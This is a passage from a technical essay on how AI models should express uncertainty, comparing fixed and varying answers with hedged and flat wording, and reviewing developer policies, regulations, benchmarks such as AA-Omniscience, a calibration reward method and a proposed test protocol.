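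Hedging tells all 1,000 people that the year is doubtful, but they may drop the hedge when they copy the year into a concert programme. If the fixed answer is wrong, all the programmes will then give the same wrong year. With varying answers, the programmes would give different years, which might prompt someone to check. Whether this is worth another 140 wrong answers depends on how likely anyone is to compare the programmes. Such a comparison seems unlikely for most facts, but the benefit could be considerable for a fact that many people record.

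Janus mainly objects to the certainty itself. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning probabilities no more confident than its data justify, but text-davinci-002 seemed to have "unsubstantiated confidence" in very specific outcomes. The sharpness of a model's probabilities carries information, and the later training had damaged it. Raising the temperature didn't restore it. The answers hardly changed at 1.4 and quickly turned into nonsense at 1.9.

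One of Janus's examples complicates the objection. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in nearly the same words every time that there is no one answer to the question, often with a probability above 99% for the next token. Its answer was fixed and hedged, but the hedge was silly because bugs are real. Such an answer is honest only if the hedge fits the model's knowledge.

The post on KL penalties, which are used in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original distribution, goes further than Janus and argues that collapsing onto one output would be a flaw even if that output were the best. Some commenters disagree, and one says that a model should choose whatever looks best given its beliefs, which is never a random choice. A reply attributes the dispute to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a probability distribution. Another commenter gives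 a practical reason for staying close to the original distribution: if people can't reliably reward the truth, pushing a model hard towards whatever they do reward will make its answers worse.

For a birth year, both sides can have what they want. The assistant should always give the most likely year, because choosing an answer is a decision. Its stated confidence describes the model's distribution over possible years, and training should preserve that information. The objection to collapse therefore applies fully to the fixed and flat assistant, but applies to the hedged one only if its 60% is no longer based on that distribution.

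In the original version of the post, Janus blamed the collapse on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and had discussed this with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. Credible sources then said that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 in another way. Janus concluded that they should have kept more than one explanation in mind. The honest way to express that uncertainty would have been to tell everyone that human feedback was probably the cause. Few people would think it more honest to name human feedback to most readers and a randomly chosen rival explanation to the rest.

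### What "I am confident" should mean

Yona and colleagues propose that when an assistant says "I am confident", it should mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it would probably give a conflicting one. These statements then describe the model's internal state, not the world. If the model is confident but wrong, it has made what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake, which only better knowledge can fix.

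The proposal has two attractions. A user can, in principle, test the model's stated confidence by asking the question again. The model also only needs to detect its internal confidence, say 60%, and choose words to match, whether or not that level of confidence is justified. This is much easier than detecting when its answers are wrong.

The varying and hedged assistant fits this meaning well. When it says it is 60% sure of 1871, it would give 1871 again about six times in ten. The fixed and hedged assistant would give 1871 every time, so the same statement from it is false. To be honest in this sense, it would have to say it was certain, and a user deciding whether to print 1871 in a programme would then be worse informed than if it had said 60%.

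The meaning of a stated confidence would also depend on settings unrelated to what the model knows. At a temperature of 0.5, the varying assistant would have to say "78% sure" instead of "60% sure", and an assistant that replayed stored answers could truthfully claim to be confident about everything.

Users are also unlikely to understand the words this way. They will take "I'm confident he was born in 1871" as a statement about the composer. Yona and colleagues compare a trustworthy assistant to a doctor who separates diagnoses from hypotheses. But a doctor who said "I'm confident it's benign" and meant only "I'd tell you the same tomorrow" would badly mislead the patient. Unless users learn this special meaning, an assistant could use the words exactly as defined and still fail the second standard of honesty.

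Yona and colleagues could answer that repeated answers matter only as evidence of an internal state. They acknowledge that post-training can make a model overconfident and that the base model often best captures the limits of its knowledge, and they list preserving that signal as an open problem. On this reading, "60% sure" from a fixed assistant could mean that the model would have answered 1871 about 60% of the time before post-training.

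In the proposal, "asked again" could refer to the assistant as it is or to an underlying state. Users can easily test the first reading by repeating the question, but an assistant that has collapsed to a single answer would then have to express confidence in every answer. The second reading is also sensible and lets that assistant honestly say 60%, but only someone with access to the model can check the figure.

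Most users would expect a third meaning, ordinary calibration, in which 60% of the claims stated with 60% confidence are right. The RLCR reward trains a model towards this, and the fixed and hedged assistant can achieve it without varying its answers.

### Repeated answers, internal signals or the truth

Each of these three meanings gives a different thing to check an assistant's words against. Repeated answers are the easiest to collect, but they are evidence of belief only when the developer has not trained or set the model to favour its best guess. They are therefore reasonable evidence for a pretrained model answering trivia questions, but unreliable for most assistants.

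Judging an assistant against its internal signals comes closest to what philosophers mean by honesty. Marsili measures insincerity against the speaker's own confidence, even when that confidence is poorly grounded. A person who sincerely repeats a false date from an old encyclopedia is mistaken and not dishonest, and the same should hold for a model that learned a wrong date in training.

A model's internal state is hard to measure. The measures that Gani and colleagues compared gave conflicting results on whether models hedge too much or too little. Wagner and Abend allow that better instruments may be possible. The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls stated probabilities the only theoretically sound method, but the paper makes an exception for a separate probability estimator trained for the purpose.

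An investigator may be able to test whether an assistant's stated confidence depends on its internal state without measuring that state perfectly. Yona and colleagues mention concept injection, in which researchers insert a representation into the model's internal activity and see whether its reports change. If a similar method could make the model less sure of 1871, an assistant that reads its own state should give a lower figure. An assistant that says "60% sure" about every minor composer would still say 60%. A drop in the figure would be better evidence of honesty than a match between two numbers, which could have other causes.

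Checking whether a single claim is true doesn't show whether it is honest. The assistant that always answers 1871 with a hedge is equally honest whether or not the composer was born that year. Accuracy over many claims is more informative. If an assistant is right on only 60% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence, either its beliefs are too strong or its words overstate them. Both mislead the user, but only overstatement is dishonest in Marsili's sense, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two.

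Developers, unlike the model, can see how often its answers are right at each level of stated confidence. A weather forecaster who learns that it rains on only 60% of the days they call 90% likely should lower both their belief and their stated forecast to 60%. If a developer knows that an assistant is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and doesn't correct this, they can't call the result an honest mistake.

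If training teaches a model how often it is wrong about claims it firmly believes, it can state lower confidence in them without misrepresenting itself, because the lower figure can express a revised belief. This partly answers the worry, raised in the 2024 faithfulness paper, that a calibrated model would have to misrepresent itself by hedging false claims it firmly believes. If the developer only adds a hedge afterwards, the answer may be more useful to the reader, but it no longer matches what the model would have produced on its own.

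In the composer example, the beliefs are calibrated by assumption, so the internal state and the long-run record both support 60%. Only the repeated answers of a fixed assistant suggest 100%, because it always gives its best guess. For a user who asks once, "The birth year is 1871, but I'm only about 60% sure" is therefore the most honest of the four assistants' answers. Mentioning 1873 would make it slightly better.

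## What a calibration standard should require

Of the four assistants, the one that gives a fixed answer with a matching hedge is best for a user who asks once. Whether developers build it depends partly on whether their own rules, the law and public benchmarks encourage it. Most of these cover the wording of uncertainty only in general terms, and they rarely cover variation in answers.

### What developers ask of their own models

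OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does. The assistant should use ordinary phrases, such as "I think" when its best guess could well be wrong and "I don't know" when it has no best guess. It should avoid percentages unless asked for them. Under this rule, the answer about the composer would be something like "I think he was born in 1871". The assistant would probably use the same phrase at 60% and 80% confidence, so the user learns that there is some doubt but not how much.

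OpenAI also ranks outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no numbers attached, so it doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose that hedging a right answer costs the user *g* and hedging a wrong one saves them *s*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, hedging is worthwhile when

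$$(1-p)\,s > p\,g.$$

*s* has to be more than 1.5 times *g* at 60%, and more than nine times *g* at 90%. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice to hedge more when mistakes are serious.

The section on uncertainty doesn't cover what should happen when someone asks the same question twice. The closest rule, in the section on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. The fixed and flat assistant would meet this rule, but the two varying assistants might not.

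Developers and users can override the advice on uncertainty because it is a "guideline", the lowest of the five levels of authority listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A stricter rule forbids the assistant from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and answering "1871" without a hedge arguably breaks that rule.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its models against the Spec, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87% of 596 prompts covering 225 separate points. The model answers each prompt once, and its score is the median of five scores from a grading model. Taking the median reduces the effect of variation in the grader, but one answer per prompt can't show how much the tested model's answers vary. The test also averages fewer than three prompts per point, which is too few to show how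 often answers that begin with "I think" are right.

In 2025, OpenAI's "4/4 reliability" test of o3-pro counted a question as passed only if the model got it right in all four attempts. On questions like the composer one, a fixed assistant would be right 60% of the time on a single attempt and would pass the test equally often. A varying assistant would be right 46% of the time on a single attempt but would pass only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0.1⁵). A developer optimising for this test would have a strong reason to remove variation but no reason to add hedges.

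Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for wording. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Calibration can be tested against the truth, but testing the second requirement, faithfulness, also requires a measure of Claude's confidence. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through misleading implications. This seems to rule out answering 1878 while believing that 1871 is six times as likely, even with an accurate confidence figure attached.

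The honesty section of Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't mention variation between answers. Anthropic writes that honesty should work much like an absolute rule for Claude, though it isn't one. Like OpenAI's Spec, the constitution is a company's policy for its own models, so other developers don't have to follow it.

### Laws and technical standards

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it contains little about individual answers. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to perform consistently at an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. An assistant that answers trivia questions is not normally high-risk, and even a provider that is covered could comply by publishing one overall accuracy figure, without its system ever flagging a doubtful answer to the user. Under Article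 15, the European Commission should also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include a calibration test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists "confabulation" as a risk and defines it as confidently stated but false content. This definition at least takes wording into account, since a clearly hedged error would not be confidently stated. But the profile sets no level of calibration for a model to meet.

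The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which ISO publishes with other bodies, is a useful precedent. It distinguishes between uncertainty estimated from repeated readings and uncertainty estimated in other ways, such as from a calibration certificate. A laboratory combines the two when it reports a result, because repeated readings cannot reveal every error. If a scale always reads two grams too heavy, weighing the same object again will not expose the error, and the same is true of repeating a question to a model that always gives the same wrong answer. The guide is for measuring instruments, however, and nobody is obliged to apply it to AI assistants.

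### What AA-Omniscience measures

Benchmarks may influence developers more than these documents do, because companies compete on them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult factual questions. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and a grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

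The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

One measure estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which is different from how often its answers are wrong. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones.

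In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Readers can work out the rest of this table from the published scores for Carbon and Fable, apart from small rounding errors.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
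|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |

The last column leaves out partially correct answers. Fable knew more of the answers, but it also guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

The grader uses "not attempted" only when the model gives no answer, so if 1873 is wrong, "I think it was 1873, but I'm only 30% sure" counts as incorrect, just like a flat "1873". A hedge doesn't reduce the credit for a correct answer either. On questions like the composer one, both fixed assistants would have a net score of 20 and both varying assistants −8. To maximise the net score, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and it gains nothing by telling the user how sure it is.

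The test also ignores how much a model's answers vary. Jackson and colleagues ask each question once, because the net score hardly changed when they ran the test ten times on a sample of models. But the net score can be stable even when individual answers aren't. If a model varied on all 6,000 questions as much as the varying assistant does on the composer, its net score would typically change by only about 1.2 points between runs.

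AA-Omniscience is still a useful benchmark because, unlike tests of accuracy alone, it rewards models for declining to answer when they don't know. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that it contributes 15% of the firm's overall Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A developer can therefore improve a model's ranking by teaching it to decline, but gains nothing by teaching it to answer with a suitable hedge.

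### Four possible requirements

A standard could require calibrated stated confidence, calibrated variation across answers, agreement between the two, or only that developers publish both. An assistant could meet any one of these requirements without helping users.

| Requirement | What a tester compares | How a developer could game it | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated words | Stated confidence and the truth | State 60% for every answer if 60% are right | People who ask once |
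| Calibrated variation | Agreement among repeated answers and the truth | Add random errors until agreement matches accuracy | Developers and others who can sample many answers |
| Agreement between the two | Stated confidence and repeated answers | Repeat one answer flatly | Researchers who study whether models report their own state |
| Disclosure of both | Nothing, since there is no pass mark | Choose easy questions or special settings | Regulators, researchers and companies choosing a model |

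Stating 60% confidence in every answer is the easiest trick to stop. A standard can require a model's stated confidence to have a better Brier score than the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed this test in *ConfidenceBench*.

For a more revealing check, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the share of questions a model answers correctly against the share it answers wrongly as it declines more of its doubtful answers. Suppose a model is wrong on 25% of questions and must reduce this to 5%. If it states the same confidence every time, it can only drop answers at random, and it loses 80% of its correct ones. With the AUROC of 0.71 in their simulation, the loss was 52%. It would be about 28% at 0.85 and below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

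The curve also helps compare models like Carbon and Fable. Each model has only one point on it, and a developer can move that point just by making the model decline more often. Yona and colleagues therefore want developers to show that a new method gives more correct answers at the same error rate. We can't tell from the published scores whether Fable would still answer more questions correctly than Carbon if it dropped its least certain answers until it answered only 5% of questions wrong.

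Yona and colleagues would use this curve instead of calibration error, but a standard meant to protect ordinary users would be better using both. The curve depends only on how a model ranks its answers by confidence, so a model that states 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong would have a perfect curve. But someone who asks that model one question and reads "95% sure" would be badly misled.

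Requiring calibrated variation could make an assistant less accurate. Suppose an assistant is asked for the years of various events, always gives the year it considers most likely, and is right on 60% of questions. Its repeated answers to each question agree 100% of the time, so it fails the requirement. The developer could make it pass by having it give a random different year in 40% of conversations. Its most common answer to each question would then appear 60% of the time and be right on 60% of questions, which is perfect calibration. But a user's chance of getting the right year would fall from 60% to about 36%, and the answers would vary equally on every question, whatever the model knew.

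### Training the samples to agree only when they are right

Developers can also try to make variation informative. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, do this with a method called Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). During training, the model answers each question eight times. A correct answer earns more if the other answers agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't. With *Z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* the share of the other answers that agree, the reward is

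$$R = Z + \lambda\,[\,Z a + (1-Z)(1-a)\,].$$

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Yu and colleagues used CSR to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, then tested them on it and three other question sets. They converted semantic entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1. On average, the Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The same model trained with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, had a calibration error of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.70. The CSR and RLCR figures aren't quite comparable, because CSR's used 16 answers per question and RLCR's used one. CSR's accuracy stayed within two points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

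These are good results for anyone who can draw several samples, and they show that training doesn't have to destroy the signal in repeated answers. But the reward doesn't aim for calibration in the strict sense. Suppose λ is 1.2 and the model faces many questions like the composer one:

- Always answering 1871 earns 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32 on average.
- Giving a different wrong year every time earns 1.20.
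- Giving the three years at the rates the model believes earns about 1.14.

The calibrated behaviour receives the lowest reward. At this weight, the best policy is to repeat the most likely answer if its probability is above about 55%, and otherwise to give wrong answers that differ from each other. Training probably improved the models' calibration because their wrong answers had agreed too often and training made them more varied, not because the reward favours giving an answer 60% of the time when the model believes it is 60% likely to be correct. When Yu and colleagues left out the separate reward for correctness, accuracy fell to about 3%, as one would expect from a reward that favours varied wrong answers.

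Their confidence figure is also slightly too low. For the composer it would be 0.41, although a varying assistant with these beliefs is right 46% of the time. For any perfectly calibrated model, the figure is lower than the accuracy of an answer sampled from the model, unless all the possible answers are equally likely, when the two are equal. A standard that used this figure would slightly penalise models whose variation was exactly right.

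CSR does little for someone who asks a question only once. The assistant still answers without expressing uncertainty, and the user sees the confidence figure only if the developer calculates and displays it.

### What to require and what to publish

A standard for assistants should require the confidence they state to be calibrated, because most users see only one answer. It should also require developers to publish how much their models' answers vary and how closely that variation matches the stated confidence, without setting a pass mark for either. A minimum score for the match would fail an assistant that hedges but gives the same answer every time, although it is the most honest of the four types towards a user who asks once. The same minimum would pass an assistant that repeats one answer without hedging.

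Publishing how much a model's repeated answers vary is still worthwhile, because developers who rely on repeated sampling to catch mistakes need to know if the answers nearly always agree and are often wrong. The most informative disclosure would compare the assistant with the same model before post-training, to show how much of the original variation training had removed. Outsiders can't currently measure this for the largest models.

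### A test protocol

One practical test would use 1,000 short factual questions with verified answers, including many about obscure subjects. The tester would keep most of the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the two sets was only 0.2 points, so training on the public questions doesn't seem to have distorted its results so far.

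The tester would then follow these steps:

1. Ask each question 20 times in separate conversations, with the settings that ordinary users get and no stored answers. The prompt shouldn't ask for a confidence figure, since most users don't.
2. Have a second model read each response and return the answer in a short form, along with the probability that the wording conveys. A flat answer counts as 100% unless tests with human readers suggest a lower figure.
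3. Have the second model group the 20 short answers by meaning, then mark each group as right or wrong.
4. For each response, record whether it is right (*Z*), the confidence its wording conveys (*c*) and the share of the other 19 responses that agree with it (*a*).

Evaluators should read the wording of all 20 responses because stated confidence can vary even when the answer doesn't, as Yu and colleagues found in a Llama model trained with RLCR. People should also rate a few hundred of the responses, since language models don't always interpret hedges the way human readers do.

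Three averages then cover the three comparisons:

$$\text{words and truth: } \overline{(c-Z)^2} \qquad \text{samples and truth: } \overline{(a-Z)^2} \qquad \text{words and samples: } \overline{|c-a|}$$

Lower is better for all three measures. The table shows what the four assistants would score on a large set of questions like the composer one, with enough samples to remove the effect of chance. The last column shows the RLCR reward, which is the share of right answers minus the gap between words and truth, so higher is better.

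| Assistant | Right answers | Words and truth | Samples and truth | Words and samples | Right answers minus words gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hedged | 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Varying and flat | 46% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Fixed and flat | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Varying and hedged | 46% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.24 |

The varying and hedged assistant has the lowest gap, or ties for it, in all three comparisons, partly because it is easy to state accurate confidence in an answer that is probably wrong. It also gives fewer right answers. The fixed and hedged assistant ranks first in the last column, which accounts for both the gap and the number of right answers. A standard should therefore set its pass mark on that score, and also require stated confidence to do better than a constant figure.

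Twenty samples are enough for these averages, since chance differences in *a* would add only about 0.01 to the second score for the varying assistants. The number of questions limits precision more. With 1,000 questions, overall accuracy is uncertain by about three points either way. If only 100 of those questions get answers that sound about 70% likely, the accuracy of that group is uncertain by nine or ten points. Measuring it to within five points would take more than 300 questions at that level of confidence.

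A smaller test could use Xia and colleagues' rephrasing check and their measure of whether a model's confidence differs between answers with different meanings. Neither requires knowing the right answer, so testers could also use them on unsettled questions. Asking 100 of the questions in five new wordings each would add 500 responses.

The main burden is the number of model calls. Each question needs 20 calls to the assistant, 20 to read the responses, one to group the answers and one to mark the groups. That makes 42,000 calls for 1,000 questions, compared with about 12,000 for one run of AA-Omniscience. Grouping by comparing every pair of answers would take 190 calls per question instead of one. In the CSR tests, which used 16 samples, pairwise comparisons made up 120 of the 136 judgements per question. Yu and colleagues found that simple word overlap could replace these comparisons with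 almost no change in average calibration error, although AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06 and the method did worse on answers in full sentences.

If the assistant uses 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the full test takes about 40 million tokens from the assistant alone. A large developer could easily afford this for each major release, but a small research group might not. The part that matters most to ordinary users, comparing the assistant's words with the truth, takes only 3,000 calls. Each question needs one call to answer it, one to read the response and one to mark it. Regulators or independent testers could therefore repeat this part often and leave the full test to developers.
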